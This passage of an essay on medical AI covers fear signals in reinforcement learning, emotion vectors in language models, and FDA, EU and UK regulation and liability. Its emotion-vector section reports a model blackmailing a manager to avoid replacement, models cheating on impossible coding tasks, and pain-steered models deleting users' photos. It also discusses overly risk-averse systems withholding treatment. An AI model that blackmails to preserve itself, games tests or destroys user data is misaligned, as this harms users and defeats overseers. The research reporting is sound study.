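Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) built and tested a narrower system in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The agents in the paper used a neural network to estimate Q, the total future reward from each action in each situation. The network learns from recent experience. Once an agent has learned to avoid a disaster, its recent experience no longer includes disasters, so the network gradually loses what it had learned about them and the agent makes the same mistake again.

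Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model F. It estimates the probability that a catastrophe is only a few steps away, and the number of steps is called the fear radius. Half of its training examples are situations that came just before a catastrophe, and it keeps a permanent store of these. The agent then updates its estimate of an action's value towards

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

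Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, max Q is the value of the best action available there, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty.

In one of their test games, a player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill, but falls off if it goes too far. Suppose that the player is near the top and the first network has forgotten the drop. With invented values for everything except λ, the calculation looks like this:

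| Move | Reward plus future value | F | Target if λ = 40 | Target if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.95 + 20 = 20.95 | 0.30 | 8.95 | 20.80 |
| Down | 0.95 + 19.5 = 20.45 | 0.04 | 18.85 | 20.43 |

The agent learns to go down with a fear factor of 40, the value Lipton and colleagues used in this game. It would still go up and risk the fall with 0.5, the value they used in three Atari games. The warning signal is the same in both columns, so an accurate warning is useless if the penalty is too small.

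On the hill, ordinary agents kept falling off, while all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing the ordinary network its past catastrophes more often did not help. In a pole-balancing game, a fear radius of five steps sometimes failed because the warning came only when the pole was already certain to fall. A radius of 20 gave earlier, more gradual warnings. In the Atari games, agents with a fear model always scored higher than ordinary agents, but in Seaquest they died about as often, so a fear signal can improve performance without improving safety.

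Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward an agent loses through fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best strategy spends at most a share ε of its time near catastrophe, the agent loses at most λε in average reward. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, that is 0.005 per step. In medicine, however, the best strategy often spends much more time near catastrophe. A surgeon repairing a burst aneurysm is close to it throughout the operation, and the proof then allows a large loss. The agents also had to reach catastrophe repeatedly before they learned what to fear. A medical system would have to learn this from simulations or past records.

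### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Man and Damasio propose a robot that has to look after itself. The design is based on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep conditions such as body temperature within the range they need to survive. The robot would monitor equivalents such as battery charge, heat and damage to a soft outer skin. Leaving the safe range would count as bad for the robot and returning as good, and these signals would guide everything it did. Man and Damasio call the result an "artificial equivalent of feeling", according to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*.

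Both also contributed to a later paper, *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023). It argues that existing work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise and display emotion but leaves out affect, and that this omission encourages sociopathic behaviour. It proposes that AI must itself be vulnerable to have full empathy, because a machine for which damage is bad has a basis for treating harm to others as bad too. Both papers argue for a design without testing a working machine.

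Moving from self-protection to concern for others is the hardest step. A ventilator with a low battery could protect itself by slowing down, but the patient needs it to run at full power until someone brings a replacement. A designer could instead make the patient's oxygen level one of the conditions the machine must maintain. That would be safer, but the machine would be responding to a measurement of the patient, as ordinary ventilator alarms already do, and its vulnerability would not contribute to the patient's safety.

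### Emotion-like states in language models

Language models may have something like fear without anyone designing it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal numbers as it processed the stories. They averaged the recordings for each emotion to get its characteristic pattern, or vector.

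The vectors also respond to danger described without emotional language. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives the example of a user who has taken the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the stated dose rises to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less active, before the model begins its reply.

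Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by steering the model with them, the same technique used in the trials of relationship-seeking chatbots. In one test, the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the manager responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the manager in 22% of trials. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail, which somewhat supports the idea that a little anxiety restrains bad behaviour.

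The vectors had other effects that matter for patients. On programming tasks with impossible requirements, the model cheated in about 5% of trials with "desperate" strongly suppressed and about 70% with it strongly increased, sometimes with no sign of emotion in its writing. Steering towards "afraid" made its replies harsher. When steered towards "loving", it told a user who believed his paintings predicted disasters that this was a gift.

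States that resemble pain are a worse basis for caution. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a pain-like direction in the internal numbers of 25 open models. It responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering, and fear showed the opposite pattern. When they strengthened the pain-like state in Qwen 2.5 models, the models chose to delete the user's photos, another model or themselves in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% normally. Strengthening fear increased these choices much less. The largest model they describe in detail still answered factual questions as accurately as before, so a knowledge test would have missed the change. The experiment does not refute Christov-Moore and colleagues, because these models had no body to maintain, but it gives reason not to assume that a machine's own distress will make it kinder.

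Zhou tested fear more directly, on a model that judges from photographs whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. The model initially identified ten of 37 unsafe buildings, with no false alarms. Zhou extracted a fear direction from pictures of frightening scenes, excluding any that showed damaged buildings, and added it to the model. The model then identified 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings but wrongly called ten of the 28 safe buildings unsafe. Subtracting the direction stopped the model from calling any building unsafe, while a random direction and a happiness direction had no significant effect. Adding the fear direction therefore made the model more likely to call buildings unsafe, but no better at telling which ones were.

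### Functional and felt states

An emotion-like state is functional if it plays the role of an emotion, so that danger strengthens it and it changes what the system does next. It is felt if the system experiences it. The steering experiments are evidence only of functional states. Sofroniew and colleagues draw no conclusion about experience, and they note differences from human emotion. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and fictional characters, and these vectors seem to follow the current passage rather than last through a conversation.

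An alarm that feels nothing protects a patient just as well, provided it goes off at the right time. Feeling matters more to the argument that machines cannot care, because a functional state would not supply the goodwill that Ryan and Baier require for trust. Feeling would also matter for the machine's own sake. As Tagliabue and colleagues note, people usually treat pain in humans and animals as enough to warrant moral protection, so a machine that really suffered when it made mistakes would create a new ethical problem.

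### Objections

Caution can harm patients who need prompt treatment. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that one way of inducing fear often made language models extremely averse to risk, and some almost never accepted a gamble. In a hospital, such a system might withhold a clot-dissolving drug from a stroke patient while waiting for a doctor. *Embedding Fear in Medical AI* proposes that the module should only flag risky actions, tolerate more risk in emergencies, and continue low-risk care until someone responds.

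This is a reasonable answer if staff are available and the software recognises the emergency, but it still leaves a bias towards doing nothing. If operating on the aneurysm carries a 7% risk of disaster and leaving it alone carries a 12% risk (the second figure is invented), a module that assesses only the risk of operating will warn against the safer choice. The module should estimate the risk of every option, including waiting, especially since most of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests were omissions.

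An internal signal can also be miscalibrated, like other measures of confidence. The best argument for using one is that it may contain information that the answer does not. Steering a model towards "desperate" sometimes increased cheating without any sign in the text, so someone monitoring the vector could notice a problem that a reader would miss. Anthropic suggests using the vectors as an early warning, and cautions that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to hide the underlying state. But the Tylenol example involves a danger that the model recognised. If a chatbot mistakes a heart attack for muscle strain, its failure to recognise the danger may also keep its "afraid" vector low.

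The third worry is that users may trust the system too much. *Embedding Fear in Medical AI* lists greater trust among the benefits of a cautious machine, but claiming that software is afraid of hurting patients could raise trust even if the software makes just as many errors. Anthropic likewise warns that attributing human emotions to models can lead to misplaced trust. Defenders can reply that the module would show clinicians which risk factor triggered it, so they could judge each warning themselves. That would help, but it would work just as well if the maker called the signal a risk alert, which wouldn't raise the question of whether the machine cares.

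### Testing a fear signal

An assessor would need to know whether the signal predicts danger in new cases. The developer should finalise the signal and its limits, then record it on consultations not used to build it. These should include confident, fluent answers that doctors have judged dangerous, because other measures of confidence miss these errors. The warning also has to come early enough for someone to act, unlike the five-step warning in the pole-balancing game.

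A signal that predicts danger may still change behaviour in the wrong way. Testers can run the same cases with the signal on and off, and count harmful recommendations, omissions and unnecessary referrals separately. Developers who steer the model itself should also check for side effects such as harshness or cheating.

Finally, the signal has to do better than a plain risk threshold that raises the same number of alarms. Zhou tested this by lowering the probability at which the unsteered model called a building unsafe until it flagged 38 buildings, as many as the steered model had. The published figures imply that the threshold found 25 of the 37 unsafe buildings and raised 13 false alarms, while the model steered with fear found 28 and raised 10. Fear did better, but a difference of three buildings on each count is weak evidence, and a better-calibrated threshold might close the gap.

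A medical test would have to be much larger. Suppose 10,000 consultations contain 100 severe errors and doctors have time to review 500 answers. A plain threshold selects 500 answers that include 60 of the errors, and the fear signal selects 500 that include 70. If 20 errors appeared only in the fear signal's selection and ten only in the threshold's, a gap at least this large would arise by chance alone about one time in ten.

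## What regulators ask for and who is answerable

A developer can run every test described so far without showing anyone the results. A regulator's power to demand them depends on whether the product counts as a medical device, which depends mainly on what its maker intends it for.

### Why a general chatbot can fall outside device law

American law defines a medical device largely as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Suppose two companies build products on the same language model. One sells an app that tells people with chest pain whether to go to hospital. The other sells a general assistant whose terms say it is not for diagnosis or treatment. A man with chest pain might get the same reply about muscle strain from both. The first company would normally need the FDA's authorisation to sell its app, but the second can usually sell its assistant without showing the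 FDA any evidence.

FDA can look beyond the disclaimer to how a company designs and advertises its product. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises companies to review realistic outputs and conversations as well as their own claims. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wants a clearer rule, and in April 2026 it pressed Congress to require FDA review when a chatbot's output functions as clinical care rather than general information, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026).

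That rule would treat the two products alike because their users face similar risks. But it might apply to a general assistant whenever someone mentioned a symptom, and its maker could respond by refusing all health questions, which would leave people who have no doctor worse off. A rule based on what the company has built may be more practical. A company that adds a dedicated space for medical records, as OpenAI has, will find it hard to argue that health advice is incidental to its product.

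Some tools with an obvious medical purpose are exempt too. Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to clinicians does not count as a medical device if it meets certain conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption does not cover software for patients. But the experiments on automation bias suggest that the opportunity to review is weak evidence that clinicians will catch an error.

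### FDA's discussion paper

FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 is about generative AI in products that count as medical devices. It is not policy, and FDA's page on it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper sets no expectations about evidence, does not specify which generative AI functions are devices, and leaves open whether FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA published a similar paper on AI in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later.

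The FDA suggests placing each function of a product on a grid according to how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information without directing an action, giving information that directs an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously.

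Innolitics reports that advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison-ivy rash ranks low on the risk grid. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin or on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software takes no action itself. Severity still matters when the software does act by itself, so prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

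Adding "talk to your doctor" to advice would not lower its position on the grid. The FDA is also considering whether products for patients should rank higher, because patients are less able to recognise a wrong answer. It would judge a chatbot on whole conversations, because a chatbot may begin with facts about heartburn and end by telling the man to stay at home.

Before authorisation, a product would go through something like a doctor's training: tests of separate skills, then confirmation in more realistic conditions. FDA would want tests of the finished product, including its instructions, filters and retrieval, rather than of the underlying model alone. A company would choose from ten benchmark elements according to its product's intended use and risk:

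| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Sends people to urgent care in time, without sending everyone |
| Staying within its scope | Resists tricks and emotional pressure, but does not refuse questions it should answer |
| Calibration and deferral | Admits uncertainty and hands over to a clinician when it should |
| Clinical knowledge | Follows current guidelines and knows which drugs are unsafe together |
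| Gathering information | Asks for missing facts and does not settle on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation and measurement | Adjusts doses for weight and kidney function, and notices impossible values |
| Communication | Uses language the patient understands, without coercion or encouraging automation bias |
| Reliability | Gives consistent advice across repeated runs, rewordings and long conversations |
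| Performance across groups | Works for people with different accents, dialects and levels of literacy |
| Acting through other software | Notices when a tool fails and asks a person before an irreversible step |

This list covers most of the failures that earlier tests found. A chatbot that told the student with a severe headache to lie down, without asking how the headache began, would do badly on gathering information even if it scored 95% on licensing questions. But FDA has not proposed pass marks. A chatbot that missed none of 300 independent test emergencies could still have a true miss rate of 1%. Lenz (2026) objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper never explains how developers should write the requirements that would determine the pass marks, which arguably needs to be settled first.

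The FDA would expect the experts who grade the model's answers to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, even if the "expert" is another language model. This removes a conflict of interest, but the experts could still share blind spots with the model they are grading.

Benchmarks may not predict performance with real patients, so FDA proposes five forms of clinical confirmation, in rising order of rigour:

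1. The company runs the product on information from real past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the product runs during live care, but its outputs do not affect anyone's treatment.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the product.
4. Clinicians judge what the product did in real cases.
5. Researchers follow patients in a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

Not every product would need a prospective study, but the first two forms cannot show how anyone responds to the advice. An actor can test whether the product asks good questions. However, an actor trained for the part may not misread the reply as the Oxford participants did, and is not having a heart attack, so does not have to decide whether to go to hospital. For an app that advises people at home about chest pain, only a prospective study, out of the five forms, would show whether they go to hospital when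 they should.

Many device makers build on another company's model and cannot find out how it was trained or when it will change. FDA is therefore considering a voluntary, confidential file in which the model's supplier would describe its architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures, its results for different groups, and any commitment to give notice of updates. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could refer FDA to the file without seeing its contents. Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

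The file would help reviewers, but a supplier with few medical customers has little reason to submit one. Hospitals could not read it, so it would be of limited use to them. A promise to warn device makers before each update may be more useful than the rest of the file, because an update can immediately invalidate their tests.

### What doctors, companies and patients asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reported on 3 November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

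The AMA called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and still allows innovation, and, in a separate liability framework, for clear accountability. Provider groups argued that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

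The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model suppliers and health systems, supported the grid but wanted objective criteria and worked examples. It warned that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around the categories instead of the risks. It also objected to testing for "competency", a word that might suggest a product has general, human-like ability, and preferred tests of specific tasks. Both are good points. A specific task, such as "recognise which adults with chest pain need an ambulance", is also easier to test.

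The Chamber is less convincing when it argues that FDA should not presume that products for patients are riskier. It is right that information for a later appointment is safer than advice to change a medicine now. But laypeople in the experiments on trust believed inaccurate medical answers about as readily as doctors' answers, so a company that wants an exception to that presumption should have to show why its users would be less easily misled.

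The clearest evidence of patients' views comes from an earlier FDA consultation, which covered monitoring AI devices in use. Healthcare Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting of problems, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted FDA to rely on its existing rules. In the same consultation, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) asked for risk-based monitoring standards for vendors and for help with the infrastructure that monitoring requires. Each group mostly wanted others to do the work. A small hospital probably cannot check a model's performance by itself, but the manufacturer relies on the hospital to learn what happened to patients.

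The comments do not bind FDA, but a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the exercise would inform future guidance. Sources disagree on whether any device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. MedTech Dive reported that none did, while Innolitics counts UpDoc's insulin assistant as one.

### Proof beforehand or monitoring afterwards

The most consequential proposal is that FDA might accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before authorisation if the company monitors the product closely afterwards. The company could repeat its benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance as patients, data or the model change.

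Innolitics has urged this trade on FDA since 2024, and it would suit the companies Innolitics advises. Innolitics argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, often months before anyone uses the product. Such a study can cost more than a small company can afford, and it cannot reveal problems that appear only with real users. Monitoring continues after the model changes and covers the actual operating profile, which no one can fully reproduce in advance.

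The arithmetic partly supports this. A company that tests 3,000 independent cases without a severe error can claim a severe error rate below one in 1,000. If clinicians then review 1,000 random conversations a month for 27 months and find no severe errors, the combined 30,000 cases support a claim of a rate below one in 10,000. But that claim holds only if the product stays the same throughout, and a main argument for monitoring is that the product will change.

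Monitoring also finds errors only after patients have received them. Suppose an update raises the severe error rate to one in 1,000 conversations, and the product has 100,000 conversations a month. Patients will receive about 100 severe errors in the first month. Clinicians who review 1,000 of those conversations and recognise every error they see have a 63% chance of finding at least one. A company may also be slow to withdraw a product that thousands of people already use and pay for.

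Lenz, who advises device companies, notes that FDA has offered this kind of trade before, in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice. She adds that FDA may need new legal powers to impose the proposed controls after release. Without those powers, FDA would be giving up evidence in return for monitoring it could not enforce.

FDA already runs a limited version of the trade in a pilot called TEMPO, announced in December 2025. Selected manufacturers can supply digital health devices to some Medicare patients without first obtaining the authorisation they would normally need. The pilot covers chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression, and FDA planned to choose about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. The devices need not use generative AI. Patients receive them through providers in ACCESS,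 a Medicare programme that ties payment to results, and manufacturers must collect and report performance data. FDA has agreed not to enforce certain requirements while these data are collected, but it has not found the devices safe and effective.

TEMPO avoids some weaknesses of ordinary harm reports because the number of patients is known, a provider is responsible for their care, and an outcome such as blood pressure is easy to measure. It is still weaker than a trial if it has no comparison group. In the Therabot trial, depression scores also fell among people on the waiting list, so in a pilot without a control group, researchers would have credited the chatbot with the whole improvement.

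Accepting less proof before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards is reasonable where mistakes show up quickly, do little harm and are easy to reverse. A blood pressure app that gives poor advice on diet may meet these conditions. Advice about chest pain is too dangerous for this approach, because a missed heart attack can kill within hours and the company may never hear of it. Companies should monitor such products in addition to providing the proof required beforehand, and should release them in stages, starting with a few hundred patients whom clinicians follow up.

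### The European Union and Britain

European device law also starts from the purpose that the maker states, so a general chatbot can fall outside it in much the same way. Under this law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, and in class III, the highest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. An app that tells people whether chest pain needs an ambulance could therefore be in class III, the same class as an artificial heart valve. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess products in class IIa or above before sale.

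The EU's AI Act treats medical AI that needs such an assessment as high-risk. Makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, build in automatic logs, and design the system so that people can oversee and stop it. Hospitals must assign that oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A 2026 revision delayed these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For uses the Act lists separately as high-risk, such as triage of emergency patients, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

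Device law still applies to medical products in the meantime, so the delay mainly postpones the specific duties on data, logs and oversight. A European Commission proposal of December 2025 would go further and stop most of the high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices, to avoid overlap with device law. Since August 2025, the Act has required suppliers of general-purpose models to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. This documentation covers some of what FDA's voluntary file would contain, but supplying it is compulsory.

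Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its device regulations date from 2002 and also depend on a product's intended purpose. They still place much software in the lowest risk class, where makers can declare their own products compliant. The regulator, the MHRA, plans to move more software into higher classes, and the government set up a national commission in 2025 to advise on rules for AI in healthcare. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents.

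The health service in England asks for something closer to assurance. Its clinical safety standards require a safety case from both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the hospital or other organisation that deploys it. Each must appoint a clinician as clinical safety officer to take responsibility for that work. The hospital's own safety case is valuable because the software may be safe only on wards that have a pharmacist.

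### One wrong dose

Before trusting a system, an assessor should also ask what happens when it fails. If nobody can reconstruct an error, nobody has to report it, nobody can switch the system off and nobody pays for the harm, the system's maker has little reason to find out whether the safety case was wrong. Accountability is therefore part of the evidence for trusting the system, as well as a way to deal with harm afterwards.

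Suppose that a hospital uses an assistant that drafts prescriptions from patients' records. A woman weighing 80 kilograms has a blood clot and very weak kidneys. Doctors usually treat such clots with 1 milligram of the blood thinner enoxaparin per kilogram twice a day, but the kidneys remove the drug, so a patient like her should get 80 milligrams only once a day. The assistant drafts a prescription for 80 milligrams twice a day. Her doctor approves it, and two days later she has a serious bleed. In this invented case, all four parties contributed:

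| Party | What went wrong | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Released a version that often skips the last rows of long laboratory tables | Version history and notices to customers |
| Developer of the assistant | Switched to the new version without repeating its kidney tests | Model version behind each draft, with test results for each version |
| Hospital | Turned off a pharmacy alert about kidney function because it sounded too often | Log of settings, with the name of whoever changed them |
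| Clinician | Approved the draft without opening the kidney results | The draft, the final prescription, and what the clinician opened in between |

If the hospital has kept the exact input and the supplier can still run the versions from before and after the update, investigators can run that input 20 times on each. If the new version gives the wrong dose 17 times and the old one never does, the update is almost certainly a cause. Otherwise, investigators have only the dose and the doctor's signature in the chart.

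Records of overrides can also prevent harm. If doctors had corrected the same mistake for other patients that week, someone who read the log could have acted before the woman received her first dose. These logs hold sensitive patient information and can be used to police staff, so a hospital needs to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

The law already requires some reporting of harm from medical devices. An American hospital that learns that a device may have contributed to a death must tell FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and a manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury. In the EU, manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident and ten to report a death. These duties do not cover a general chatbot that falls outside device law. Reporting also depends on someone suspecting the software, and a report of "bleeding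 after an overdose" would reveal little unless it included the model version. The American Hospital Association has asked FDA to update its reporting system for problems specific to AI, such as unstable algorithms, according to 24x7's *AHA urges FDA adopt risk based oversight AI enabled medical devices*.

Someone also has to be able to stop the assistant that night. The pharmacist on duty could have the authority to turn off drafts for blood thinners and return the ward to manual prescribing, which is a safe state only if enough staff are on hand. The developer should be able to restore the previous version. Only the supplier can keep that version running, so the developer needs a contract that requires the supplier to do so before an accident happens.

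### When the clinician takes the blame

The doctor is the easiest person to blame, because the doctor's name is on the prescription. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure and protect the company that made it.

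The objection has force here because the doctor did not choose the model, was not told about the update and did not turn off the alert. If one draft in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, a doctor who approves 60 a day will see one about every 17 working days, after roughly a thousand drafts that were fine. The physicians who checked CORA's answers missed most of its mistakes. A hospital that relies on the doctor's signature under these conditions can predict that some errors will get through.

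Developers can reply that doctors are trained professionals who can reject any draft, that hospitals change the settings, and that doctors would have less reason to check if they had no liability. These points are valid but incomplete. The woman's kidney results could be opened with one click, and prescribing a blood thinner without looking at them is careless with or without software.

Each party should be responsible for what it could have known and changed. The doctor should answer for ignoring an available result, the hospital for the alert and for how much time it allows for checking, the developer for releasing an untested version, and the supplier for failing to announce a change that it knew could affect customers. A supplier can undo this division with a contract that makes the hospital cover all losses. A hospital should treat the liability clause as evidence about the product.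 If a company says its tool almost never makes a dangerous mistake but will not pay when it does, the company is less confident than it claims, or at least wants others to carry the risk.

### Lawsuits over advice and the new European rules

Courts have begun to receive cases about medical advice from general chatbots. In 2026 the parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on combining drugs. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI the same year, alleging that its chatbots had presented themselves as licensed medical professionals.

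The two cases require different proof. The parents have to show that the advice led to the death, and a defendant can argue that the user would have taken the drugs anyway or ignored the chatbot's warnings. A state that objects to a false claim of a medical licence may not need to show that anyone was injured, because the conversation is most of the evidence. Suits like the state's are easier to win, but they would not help the man with chest pain, because his chatbot never claimed to be a doctor.

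In the United States, FDA's method of review can also affect whether a patient can sue. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that manufacturers are protected from many state-law claims over devices that have passed the agency's most demanding review. They usually don't have that protection for devices that reach the market by a lighter route, which relies on similarity to an existing product. If FDA accepts less proof in exchange for monitoring, giving the company that protection too would make little sense, since patients would bear more of the uncertainty.

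The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, even when the maker supplies it for free. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The woman who bled could claim against the assistant's developer, and against the model supplier if the model was a defective component. A company stays liable for defects that arise from updates under its control.

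The directive also makes records more important. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions, which is much easier with good logs. National law still governs negligence claims against the doctor or the hospital.

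It is less certain that the directive covers bad advice from a general chatbot. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who did so was injured. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the inaccurate health advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information as such. A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong reply about chest pain is only information, like the newspaper's advice. The man's family could answer that the newspaper merely printed someone's advice, while the chatbot's software produced the reply, so the fault lies in the product itself. The family's argument seems stronger, but no ruling under the new directive has tested it.
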